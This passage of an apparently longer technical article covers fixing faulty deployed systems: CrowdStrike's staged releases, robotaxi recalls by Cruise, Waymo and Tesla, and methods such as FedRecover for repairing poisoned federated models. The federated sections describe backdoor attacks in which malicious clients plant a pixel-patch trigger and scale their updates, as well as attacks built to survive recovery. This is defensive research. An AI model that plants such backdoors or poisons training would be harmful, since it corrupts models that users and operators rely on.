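By August 2024 CrowdStrike had introduced staged releases for pattern files. It releases a new pattern to a canary first and then to successively larger groups, called rings, and waits after each to collect data on the pattern's effects. If problems appear, it rolls the pattern back. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), customers can also set different schedules for test systems, workstations and critical machines, or pin a machine to a specific version of the patterns. Pinning protects a machine from faulty new patterns, but the machine also misses good ones.

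Microsoft requires security companies in its partner program to release updates gradually, in rings, and monitor the results, according to its *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). Microsoft also began a private preview of a system that lets security products run outside the kernel, where a crash is less likely to bring down Windows. CrowdStrike is taking part but maintains that kernel access remains critical because attackers also operate in the kernel.

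These measures reduce the chance of another mass failure, but they don't help a machine that already can't start. For such machines, CrowdStrike added a self-recovery function to the sensor, which detects repeated crashes and automatically puts the machine into safe mode. The company gives no figures on how often this has worked.

Microsoft responded with quick machine recovery, which *Resilience in action for Windows devices* (Sandhu, 2025) announced as generally available in July 2025. If a machine repeatedly fails to start, it loads a small recovery system separate from the main copy of Windows. The recovery system connects to the network, searches Microsoft's update service for a matching repair, installs it and restarts the machine. If the repair fails, the process repeats. The machine can therefore receive a correction even when neither Windows nor its security program can run.

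Quick machine recovery would have helped in July 2024 only under certain conditions. Miller (2025), in *Windows Quick Machine Recovery Could Alleviate Future CrowdStrike-Style Outages*, points out that Microsoft must first publish a repair and that the tool does not roll machines back. It rolls them forward, so affected machines stay down until someone has written the correction. Microsoft's *Quick machine recovery* describes the feature as "best-effort" and supports only wired networks and Wi-Fi with an ordinary password, which excludes some company networks. The machines that mattered most in the CrowdStrike outage were managed by organizations, and the feature is off by default on such machines, so a company that wants this protection has to turn it on before an outage.

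Since June 2026, Windows 11 has also offered a rollback of the whole machine. In *Point-in-time restore for Windows 11 is now generally available*, Vargas (2026) explains that Windows saves the system, programs, settings and local files every 24 hours by default and keeps each copy for up to 72 hours. A user can return to one of these copies without waiting for Microsoft to identify the fault, but loses every local change made since. If the fault takes more than 72 hours to appear, no copy from before the update will remain. Someone still has to start the process at the machine itself, with the recovery key if the disk is encrypted, although Microsoft plans to allow remote restoration. Vargas (2025) also warned, in *Scalable Windows Resiliency with new recovery tools*, that a restored machine is not guaranteed to start.

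## Recalls and groundings of driverless cars

A robotaxi company can deliver a correction more easily than CrowdStrike could, because it owns the cars and can update them itself. Deciding what to correct is harder, because engineers train much of the driving software on examples instead of writing it line by line. The whole fleet also runs much the same release, and a mistake can injure someone. Recall law requires robotaxi operators to describe faults and repairs in public filings. In November 2026, Alphabet's Waymo filed two recalls on one day, each apparently covering its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The cars stayed in service.

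### What a software recall involves

A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice that a vehicle or piece of equipment has a safety defect, which the manufacturer must repair for free. In the United States, the manufacturer files the recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and states the number of vehicles involved, the defect and the remedy. To fix a faulty airbag, the manufacturer writes to the owners and waits for them to visit a dealer, but it can fix faulty software by sending every car a new release wirelessly, which is called an over-the-air update.

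*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, covers 3,067 vehicles and estimates that all of them had the defect, since they all ran the affected software. Waymo owned every car, so it had no outside owners or dealers to notify. It finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025, before it decided on a recall on 2 December and submitted the report on 10 December. The recall still put a description of the fault on the public record, along with Waymo's claim to have fixed it, which NHTSA could check later.

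In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars and can take the cars off the road by restricting or suspending those permits. A recall does not do this by itself, so a company can recall its entire fleet without interrupting service. The DMV can also suspend a company's permits before the company has recalled anything.

### Cruise's crash in October 2023

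Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors, lost its permits first. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. Shepardson reported for Reuters that the impact threw her into the next lane, where a Cruise robotaxi could not stop in time and hit her. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

The recall concerned this second movement. Cruise told NHTSA that its collision detection subsystem could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed still, for instance with a pedestrian low on the ground in front of it. Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape. Engineers Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

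The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and two days later Cruise stopped all driverless driving nationwide. It filed the recall of 950 vehicles on 7 November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023). NHTSA says Cruise had already updated its test cars, which had human safety drivers. Cruise was to update the driverless cars before returning them to service.

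Cruise had a repair within about five weeks, but its driverless service never resumed. Cruise restarted supervised driving on 14 May 2024, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

The DMV also complained that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, which a technical repair could not resolve. The DMV said the video Cruise showed its officials the day after the crash ended when the car first stopped, and that they learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained it had shown them the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

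Cruise estimated that cars running the old software could have another crash of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At the rate Cruise estimated, a fleet driving that much would have such a crash every 5 to 50 weeks.

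### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers must stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a school bus but then drove on too early. Waymo traced this to an interaction between two parts of its software, one that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses, and one that predicts what other road users are about to do. The first part had not caused this problem until a release dated 20 August changed how the second makes its predictions. After that, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus it had stopped for, and moved the car on.

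Most of the fleet received that release in mid-September, and the first known violation followed on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October Waymo decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and it updated the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over clearing the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The fleet kept driving throughout.

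Violations continued after the update. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents, five of them after a 5 November letter in which Waymo reassured it about the software. Some of the cars in those five incidents may still have been waiting for the update, but that cannot explain the three or more incidents that Austin officials dated to after 17 November (The Washington Times, 2025).

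Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district wanted Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo evidently had not done so everywhere by 12 January 2026, when one of its cars passed a bus that was loading students in Austin at 7:55 a.m. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, the car stopped before any other vehicle did and sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

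Correcting the software's priorities could not prevent that violation, because human assistants also help decide whether a robotaxi moves, and one of them gave the wrong answer. Waymo could have made the software refuse to pass an extended stop arm whatever the assistant replied, but that rule would strand cars whenever the software falsely detected one.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal check on whether an earlier remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo reported that the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This shows that the repair was incomplete, but it may still have reduced violations. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and nearly a year has passed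 since. If the cars had committed three violations a week before the repair and one a week in the roughly 35 school weeks after it, the totals would be 27 before and 35 after, even though the weekly rate had dropped by two thirds.

NHTSA's public filing omits the total count, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot calculate the real rate. Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation, and the period includes the summer holidays.

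### Why a narrow fix needs wide testing

The school-bus fault was a side effect of a change Waymo made to how its cars predict the behavior of other road users. The engineers evidently had not checked well enough how the change would affect the cars around school buses. A correction can also have side effects. If engineers retrain a driving model on more examples of stopped school buses, the training adjusts weights that the model also uses for other large vehicles and other flashing lights, much as editing a language model can disturb unrelated abilities. The retrained model might wait correctly for buses but also wait behind a parked tow truck until someone intervenes.

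Engineers look for such damage with *regression tests*. They run the new version through situations that the old version handled well and examine every one it now gets wrong. The overall score isn't enough, because it can rise despite new failures. Suppose the old version fails 100 of 10,000 test scenes, and the new one fixes 60 of those but fails 20 others. The success rate rises from 99.0% to 99.4%, yet all 20 new failures could involve ambulances.

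Most of this testing has to happen in simulation, because the dangerous situations are rare. Under the rule of thumb for staged releases, showing with 95% confidence that an event is rarer than a given rate takes about three times the average interval at that rate, without an occurrence. To show that a collision happens less than once in 10 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 30 million miles without one, which takes 15 weeks at two million miles a week. For once in 100 million miles, it would need almost three years. By comparison, Waymo began sending out its school-bus repair six days after approving it.

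A simulator can replay recorded drives and vary them, for example by making the bus stop later or adding a child behind it. But recorded traffic doesn't react. If the new version brakes two seconds earlier than the real car did, the recorded car behind will drive through it unless the simulator also models how that driver would respond. The accuracy of the test then depends on the accuracy of that model, so companies also test on closed courses and public roads. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

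### Tesla's return to an earlier version

Going back to the previous release avoids the risks of a hurried patch, if the earlier release was sound. Tesla did this in October 2021 with Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance program that customers were testing in their own cars. The program steered and braked, but the driver remained responsible. Tesla released version 10.3 on 23 October, and within hours drivers reported false collision warnings and, in some cases, sudden braking.

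Tesla stopped the release, returned cars to version 10.2 and switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking on affected vehicles. On 25 October it began sending out a corrected version, 10.3.1. In its recall report to NHTSA (21V-846), Tesla said that all but 17 of the 11,704 recalled vehicles had the correction by 29 October and that it knew of no crashes or injuries. It attributed the fault to a lost connection between two chips in the car's computer, which could occur when the car woke from a standby mode. The neural networks on one chip then ran less regularly, and the software estimated other vehicles' speeds incorrectly.

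The rollback worked because drivers noticed the fault almost at once and the previous version had been in use only days before. However, owners did not have automatic braking to protect them in a real emergency during the short time Tesla kept it off.

Waymo's school-bus fault also began with an identifiable release, so reverting to the software from before 20 August should have removed it. Waymo did not report trying this in its filing. By the time engineers understood the cause, the release had been in wide use for weeks, and reverting would have undone its other improvements. Few passengers would have noticed the fault, because driving off too soon feels normal to someone inside the car.

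### Restricting roads, weather and hours

An operator can also leave the driving software unchanged and keep the fleet out of situations where it fails. Every robotaxi service has an approved *operational design domain*, which sets the roads and conditions it may drive in. Narrowing that domain is a form of selective correction, and it can take effect within hours.

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected deep floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. That day Waymo used weather-based controls and map changes to bar its cars from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists 3,791 vehicles, all of which received the restriction on the day of the incident. The restriction did not fix the software fault, so NHTSA classed it as an interim remedy and required Waymo to report a final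 one.

Authorities can also limit how many of a fleet's cars operate at different times of day. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet to at most 50 cars by day and 150 by night. New California rules let emergency officials order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

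Waymo's freeway incidents in 2026 show how hard it can be to lift a restriction safely. In six incidents in Phoenix in April, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or prioritized avoiding another hazard.

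Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles. It describes new software that recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June. News outlets reported the return in late July, for example in Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

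The behavior came back in the autumn, and Waymo counted eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three cars entered a construction zone on U.S. Route 101 on 5 November, and that another tried to get past police cars holding back traffic on Highway 280 the next day. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three more drove into coned-off lanes on 9 November. Nobody was hurt. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, and Waymo then withdrew from freeways in its other markets too.

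A freeway ban is cruder than a ban on construction zones but much easier to enforce, because a car needs only a map to avoid freeways. It can avoid construction zones only if it recognizes them, which the software was failing to do. Operators can list planned closures in advance, as Waymo did after the Phoenix incidents, but they cannot list every cone that a road crew puts out at night. School buses are even harder to avoid because they stop on ordinary streets all over a city, so an operator would have to suspend much of its service on school mornings and afternoons.

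Most of Waymo's business continued under the freeway ban. The company still provided more than half a million trips a week on surface streets, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), although some took longer. Waymo filed its two recalls on 19 November. It had already corrected the fault in one, which concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on a remedy for that fault at the end of the month, and the freeway restriction was the only measure in place.

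### What led to a full stop

| Episode | Reported harm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla beta 10.3, October 2021 | None known | Return to the previous version, then a corrected release |
| Cruise bus collision, March 2023 | Vehicle damage | Update within days |
| Cruise pedestrian crash, October 2023 | Serious injury | Halt to all driverless driving |
| Waymo school buses, from September 2025 | No collisions reported in the recall | Update while the fleet kept driving |
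| Waymo flooded road, April 2026 | Nobody aboard | Restriction by weather and place |
| Waymo freeway closures, from April 2026 | No injuries or collisions reported | Restriction, update, then a second restriction |

Only the Cruise crash, which caused a serious injury, led to a full halt of service, but the injury alone does not explain the halt. The car made the injury worse after it had already stopped, and the regulator believed that Cruise had concealed this. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and Waymo's service continued. Waymo said the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and the car had braked hard. The company reported the collision to NHTSA the same day, and NHTSA opened an investigation.

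Cruise's two crashes in 2023 are a closer comparison because they involved the same company and much of the same technology. In March, one of its cars ran into the back of an articulated bus, which bends in the middle, because the software mispredicted the bus's movement. Cruise had updated all the affected cars by 25 March and determined that the scenario would not recur, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*. The DMV let the fleet keep driving. Cruise could also explain the October fault and correct it with an update, but by then the DMV no longer trusted what Cruise told it. A regulator relies mostly on the company's own explanation when deciding whether a patch is enough.

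Waymo's explanations became less convincing for the freeway incidents because these kept recurring after each correction, and the DMV cited the failure of earlier measures when it imposed the ban. The DMV did not ground the fleet, probably because the fault was confined to a kind of road that Waymo could avoid. Restricting where Cruise's cars drove would not have contained its fault, since a car can hit a pedestrian on almost any street.

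The school-bus violations also recurred, but the best-documented ones happened in Texas and Georgia, outside the California DMV's authority. In those states, NHTSA has to investigate whether the remedy was adequate while the cars keep driving, whereas Waymo has to show that its corrections work before its cars can return to California's freeways.

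## FedRecover and the repair of poisoned federated models

Waymo could trace its school-bus fault to a release dated 20 August, but the operator of a federated model may have no such date. Google uses federated learning to train next-word prediction for its Gboard phone keyboard, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk. If an attacker controls some of the devices that train such a model, the operator usually finds out only after the model has incorporated those devices' updates.

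Detecting malicious clients takes time because it relies on statistics. A detector looks for clients whose updates differ from other clients' updates or from what their own history would predict. Honest clients with unusual data also send odd updates, so the detector has to watch each client for several rounds. Blocking a malicious client prevents further harm, but *FedTrident* (2026), which deals with models that classify road conditions, points out that the client's earlier updates still influence the final model.

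Even if the server saved the model from every round, an ordinary rollback requires knowing when the attack began. If the attacker created fake clients, any model from before they joined is free of their influence. But an attacker can also take over a genuine client that has behaved honestly for months, and then its joining date does not show when the attack began. Only the untrained model is certainly clean, so the safe remedy is to drop the malicious clients and train again from the start, which makes every honest phone or sensor repeat all its work.

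### Why subtracting the bad updates is not enough

Subtracting the attacker's saved updates from the current model takes less computation, but it goes wrong, as a small example shows. Suppose a model has a single weight, w, which starts at 0. The honest clients' data fit best at w = 1, and in each round their updates move w a fifth of the remaining distance to 1. After two rounds without an attack, w is 0.36.

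Now suppose an attacker adds 1 in the first round. The weight rises to 1.2, past the target, so the honest clients pull it back to 1.16 in the second round. If the server later subtracts the attacker's 1, it gets 0.16 instead of 0.36, because the honest clients' second update was partly a reaction to the attack and is wrong for a model that the attacker never touched.

In a real model, this happens to many weights over hundreds or thousands of rounds. *FedTrident* introduces a correction term for the effect, then simplifies the calculation to subtracting the attacker's averaged past contributions. In *FedRecover*, Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) instead tried to work out what the honest clients would have sent if the attacker had not taken part.

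### How FedRecover estimates an update

During the original training, the server saves the shared model and every client's update in each round. Once a detector has flagged the malicious clients, the server drops them, goes back to the untrained model and repeats the training. In most rounds of this repeat, it doesn't contact the remaining clients. It estimates each client's update instead, using the formula

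ĝ = ḡ + H(ŵ − w̄)

The symbols refer to one client in one round:

- w̄ is the shared model in that round of the original training.
- ŵ is the recovered model in the same round of the repeat.
- ḡ is the update that the client originally sent.
- ĝ is the estimate of what the client would send now.
- H is the Hessian, a matrix of the rates at which the client's update changes as each weight changes.

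An update here is a gradient, which gives the rate at which the client's loss (its error on its own data) changes as each weight increases. The server combines the clients' gradients, multiplies the result by a small number called the learning rate, and subtracts the product from the weights.

In the example with one weight, the honest clients' loss is (w − 1)², so their gradient is 2(w − 1), and the learning rate is 0.1. In the second round of the original training, w̄ was 1.2 and the clients sent ḡ = 0.4. In the repeat, the attacker is gone and ŵ is 0.2. The gradient rises by 2 for each unit of w, so H = 2, and the estimate is 0.4 + 2(0.2 − 1.2) = −1.6. The server subtracts 0.1 × −1.6 from 0.2 and gets 0.36, the same value that training without the attack would have given.

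The estimate is exact here because the gradient changes at a constant rate. In a neural network that rate varies, so H would have to be the average Hessian along the straight line from w̄ to ŵ for the estimate to be exact. A model with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Each client has a different Hessian, and Cao and colleagues found that using one approximation for all clients could reduce the recovered model's accuracy to nearly that of random guessing.

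They therefore use L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that approximates the product H(ŵ − w̄) without building H. It needs a few rounds of the repeat in which the client computed a real update. For each of these rounds, the server can calculate a pair of differences: how far the recovered model was from the old one, and how much the client's update changed as a result. Dividing the second difference by the first would give H if the model had only one weight, but with many weights, a few pairs give the rate of change only in some directions. The algorithm uses a single rough value for the others. Cao and colleagues kept two pairs per client.

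### The rounds in which clients still work

Errors in the estimates accumulate because each estimate depends on a recovered model that earlier estimates helped to produce. FedRecover limits these errors by collecting real updates from clients at four points.

During the *warm-up*, the first 20 rounds by default, every remaining client computes real updates, which L-BFGS needs to start. After that, in *periodic correction*, the server requests real updates from all clients at regular intervals, which also refreshes the pairs that L-BFGS uses. In *abnormality fixing*, if any number in a client's estimated update exceeds a threshold, the server discards the estimate and requests the real update from that client, because a large error would do the most damage. The server sets the threshold from the old updates, so that in any round at most one in a million of their values would exceed it. In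 *final tuning*, clients compute real updates for the last five rounds so that training doesn't end on an estimate.

Cao and colleagues removed these steps one at a time in tests on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The full method misread 7% of the test images. The error rate rose to 37% without periodic correction and to 26% without abnormality fixing. Final tuning made little difference on MNIST, but it cut the error rate from 18% to 13% on a set of shopping records.

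The number of rounds in which each client has to work is approximately

C = W + F + (T − W − F) / P

where T is the total number of rounds, W the warm-up rounds, F the final rounds and P the interval between corrections, with the division rounded down. For 2,000 rounds with 20 warm-up rounds, 5 final rounds and one correction in every 20, C is 20 + 5 + 98 = 123. Each client then works in about 6% of the rounds that full retraining would require. By default, Cao and colleagues made a correction every 10 rounds, which gives 222 client rounds and saves 88.9%. They chose 10 because the error barely changed up to that interval and eventually rose at longer ones. The formula leaves out abnormality fixing, which adds a little to the cost.

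### How close the result is to retraining

Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the recovered model can be from one retrained from scratch. Let dₜ be the distance between the two models after t rounds. Then

dₜ₊₁ ≤ r·dₜ + ηM, with r = √(1 − ημ)

Here η is the learning rate, M is the largest possible error in an estimated update, and μ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upward. Since r is less than 1, each round of training draws the two models together, while estimation errors push them apart by at most ηM. Applying this repeatedly gives

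dₜ ≤ r^t·d₀ + ηM(1 − r^t)/(1 − r)

The first term shrinks as training continues, and it is zero if both models start from the same weights. The second term approaches ηM/(1 − r), which is about 2M/μ when the learning rate is small. With perfect estimates, M would be zero and the recovered model would converge to the retrained one.

The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. It also assumes that the server takes a plain weighted average of the updates and skips abnormality fixing, and that the detector has found every attacker. Neural networks have losses with many low points, so the theorem doesn't cover them, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, and the case for using FedRecover on them depends on experiments.

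In the MNIST experiments, 100 simulated clients trained a small image-recognition network for 2,000 rounds. The malicious clients planted a backdoor by copying their training images, adding a patch of white pixels in the bottom right corner and labeling the copies as zeros. They also multiplied their updates by ten. The server used a defense called Trimmed-mean, which discards the 20 highest and 20 lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. With 40 malicious clients, the defense failed and the attack success rate was 1.00, meaning the network classified every image with the patch as a zero.

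Both FedRecover and full retraining reduced the attack success rate to 0.01, with a test error of 0.07. FedRecover saved the clients 88% of the work on average. In a similar test, the saving was nearly the same for every client, between 88.5% and 88.9%.

Two simpler repairs show that the estimates were necessary. Replaying the honest clients' old updates unchanged requires no work from the clients, but it produced a model close to random guessing. Skipping the estimated rounds and running only those in which clients compute real updates left errors of 52% to 68%, compared with 5% to 10% for FedRecover.

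An operator with enough clean data of its own can also repair the poisoned model by continuing to train it on that data. On MNIST, this took about 1,000 clean images to match FedRecover, and it worked much worse when the images had a different mix of digits from the clients' data. A federated learning server often has no such dataset.

### When the detector misses attackers

A detector may miss some attackers and flag some honest clients. Cao and colleagues tested both errors with 20 malicious clients out of 100. The attackers that escaped detection kept attacking whenever the server requested an update from them. FedRecover's test error almost matched that of retraining when the detector missed up to half of the attackers or wrongly flagged up to half of the honest clients. With plain averaging, however, FedRecover did worse once the detector missed 40% or more of the attackers.

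Those tests used an attack that makes the model worse overall. For backdoors, Cao and colleagues let the attackers the server had missed magnify their updates further to make up for the attackers it had removed. The attack success rate stayed low.

Cao and colleagues attribute this resilience to the small number of rounds in which the missed attackers can send anything new. That is probably only part of the explanation, because in the other rounds the server estimates a missed attacker's update from its old malicious one, so some of the attack continues without the attacker's help. Trimmed-mean probably mattered more. It discards the 20 highest and 20 lowest values, so it can remove all the values from the 10 missed attackers (half of 20) if those values are extreme. Plain averaging has no such protection, which is consistent with it being the exception. These tests also compare FedRecover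 with retraining that includes the same missed attackers, so a close match doesn't mean that either model is clean.

Later work found that recovery can fail when attackers prepare for it. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (2025) introduces an attack in which the remaining malicious clients design their updates to keep the model poisoned during recovery, and finds that it defeats existing methods. In the paper's defense, the server checks its own estimates and filters out suspect ones. Attackers may also coordinate to avoid detection. Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Clients Are Orchestrated*, combined a detector for such groups with a recovery step that raised accuracy on MNIST from about 9% to 90%, using at least 20 times less computation than retraining.

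Wrongly flagging and removing an honest client can damage a model in ways that average accuracy doesn't show. In their survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*, Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues (2026) note that removing a client can harm the model disproportionately if that client holds rare data. If only one hospital in a network treats a certain disease, removing that hospital might barely change the model's average accuracy but ruin its performance on that disease.

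### Four later methods

FedRecover is an early example of *federated unlearning*, which is machine unlearning for federated models. Unlearning methods for centrally trained models often need access to the training data, which a federated server doesn't have. Four later methods avoid some of FedRecover's overhead, but each has its own requirements.

Crab repeats the training from a later model. In *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue that attackers have little influence in the first rounds, so restarting from the beginning is unnecessary. After detection, the server measures how much the malicious clients contributed to each saved model and picks the latest one where that contribution is below a chosen limit. In training runs of 40 rounds, this was usually the model from round 5 to 7 when few clients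 were malicious, and from round 2 or 3 when half of them were. The honest clients then compute new updates. The server keeps the direction of each new update but scales it to the size of the old one.

Crab also saves less history, keeping only 42% of the full record. It keeps the 60% of rounds in which the model changed most and, within those, the 70% of client updates that agreed best with the combined update. Since it repeats only the saved rounds, recovery takes at most 24 rounds instead of 40. On MNIST, an attack by half of the clients reduced accuracy to 46.69%. Crab restored it to 88.11%, compared with 93.28% for retraining.

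The starting point is a compromise, because the chosen model already contains a little of the attack. When Jiang and colleagues raised the limit far enough, the server went back to a model that contained the backdoor, and the recovered model got much worse. Missed attackers make this more likely, because the server measures only the influence of the clients it has caught, and a model that looks clean enough may still contain changes made by other attackers.

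FAUN keeps the poisoned model and tries to remove the attack from it. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. It averages the last ten updates from each client detected as malicious to estimate the direction in which that client was pulling the model. It then adjusts this direction to make it as harmful as possible on a small set of clean data, and subtracts the result from the model during the first ten rounds of repair. The honest clients train during those rounds and for 40 more. On MNIST, with 6 of 20 clients malicious, the attack success rate fell from 99.8% to 0.5%, compared with 0.3% for retraining. The method depends on clean data that the operator has to collect.

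FedCARE and HF-KCU need no stored history because the client whose influence is being removed does much of the computation. *FedCARE* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) has that client train the model in reverse on its own data, increasing the model's error on that data. A generator supplies artificial examples in place of the other clients' data, and the client removes any part of an update that would make the model worse on these examples. *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) presents HF-KCU, in which the client estimates in one calculation how the weights would differ without its data.

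Both methods make sense for a client that wants to withdraw its data, or for a hacked device whose owner has regained control and still has the poisoned data. They are much less useful against fake clients that the attacker still runs, because the attacker has no reason to do either calculation honestly.

### Comparing the results

| Method | Test | Attack success before repair | After repair | After retraining | Cost of repair |
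|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRecover | MNIST, 40 of 100 clients malicious | 100% | 1% | 1% | 12% of the client work of retraining |
| FAUN | MNIST, 6 of 20 clients malicious | 99.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 124 seconds, against 406 |
| FedCARE | CIFAR-10, 1 of 10 clients | – | 0% | 0% | 200 seconds, against 7,892 |
| HF-KCU | CIFAR-10, 1 of 10 clients | 84.35% | 71.37% | 9.64% | 4.34 seconds, against 1,868 |

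CIFAR-10 is a collection of small color photographs in ten categories and is harder to classify than MNIST. The methods were also tested against different backdoors, on different networks and with different divisions of the data, so the results in the table can't be used to rank them.

Even the attack success rates don't all measure the same thing. In testing an attack that makes a model label images as zeros, Jiang and colleagues counted images that really were zeros, about a tenth of the total, as successes. Cao and colleagues left such images out. The rate of about 10% that Jiang and colleagues report after repair with Crab and the 1% for FedRecover can therefore both describe a model with no working backdoor. The 9.64% for retraining in the HF-KCU experiment is also near the level expected by chance with ten categories.

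After HF-KCU's four-second correction, the backdoor still worked 71.37% of the time, far above chance, so an operator that then restored normal service would be running a compromised model. The method was 430 times as fast as retraining but achieved only about a sixth of the reduction. One likely reason is that it limits the client's correction to 1% of the size of the model's weights, and the server then scales this down by the client's share of the data, which was roughly a tenth. Such a small change is unlikely to reduce the model's ordinary accuracy much, but it may also leave a backdoor mostly intact. Mahdavi and colleagues recommend HF-KCU as a first defense, followed by full retraining, and claim no protection against attackers who work together or adapt to it.

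Zhao and colleagues compare several methods more fairly by running them on the same MNIST task. FedRecover, Crab and FAUN all reduced attack success to below 1%. Accuracy on ordinary images varied more, with 90.4% for FedRecover, 93.7% for Crab and 97.3% for FAUN, compared with 97.8% for retraining. However, Zhao and colleagues developed FAUN and ran its competitors with the default settings from the original papers, which may not have suited this task.

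FAUN's speed advantage also depends on when training stops. FAUN ran for 50 rounds, while retraining ran for 200 and took 406 seconds, or about two seconds per round. Fifty rounds of retraining would have taken about 100 seconds, slightly less than FAUN's 124. The comparison doesn't show how good a retrained model is after 50 rounds, so it doesn't establish whether FAUN saves any time.

FedRecover took 744 seconds on this task, longer than retraining. Jiang and colleagues likewise measured 2.67 seconds per round for FedRecover on MNIST, compared with 1.47 for retraining. The 88% saving is consistent with these times because it counts only the clients' work, which FedRecover moves to the server and adds to. That is a good trade if the clients are phones with limited batteries and the server is a data center, but a poor one if the clients are a few companies with powerful computers.

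Li and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor can return after a repair. Unlearning usually damages the model somewhat, so the remaining clients train it further to restore its accuracy. When these clients used ordinary training after FedCARE's unlearning step, the final attack success rate was 45.77%, although none of them had the attacker's data. Their training had moved the weights back toward their values before unlearning.

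FedCARE prevents this by having clients freeze the *backbone* (the layers that turn an image into general features) and train only the last layer, which picks the category. The server also removes any part of the combined update that points back toward the old last layer. The rate was 0% with both measures and 20.71% with only the frozen backbone. A server that resumes normal training after a repair should therefore keep testing for the backdoor if it knows the trigger.

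### Getting the repaired model to every client

These methods let the operator undo selected contributions to training, but not repair only part of the fleet. Every client with the poisoned version needs the replacement, even if it had no contact with the attacker.

Sending out the repaired model is usually simple, because clients already receive a new model every round. Devices that are switched off or have left the program are harder to reach. The server should also reject updates that clients computed from the poisoned model, since these could pull the repaired model back toward it. Ng and colleagues describe systems that save network traffic by confining a deletion to the affected cluster of devices. For a poisoned model, this is enough only if the other clusters have not received anything trained on the attacker's updates.

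Clients that have adapted the shared model to their own data are also hard to repair. Suppose a keyboard app has spent months adjusting its copy to one person's vocabulary. If the app adjusted all the weights, the copy may still contain the backdoor, and installing the repaired model would erase what the app has learned about that person. If the app adjusted only the last layer, it can keep that layer and install a clean backbone, but the layer may need retraining because it was trained on the old backbone's features. Leaving the old backbone in place would be risky, because Li and colleagues found in their experiments that the backbone is a main carrier of the backdoor.

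A client that has kept its owner's data can install the repaired model and adapt it again. This takes computing time on the device but preserves most of the local learning. If the client has deleted the data, the operator must choose between losing that learning and keeping a model that may be faulty.

### Storage, privacy and false deletion requests

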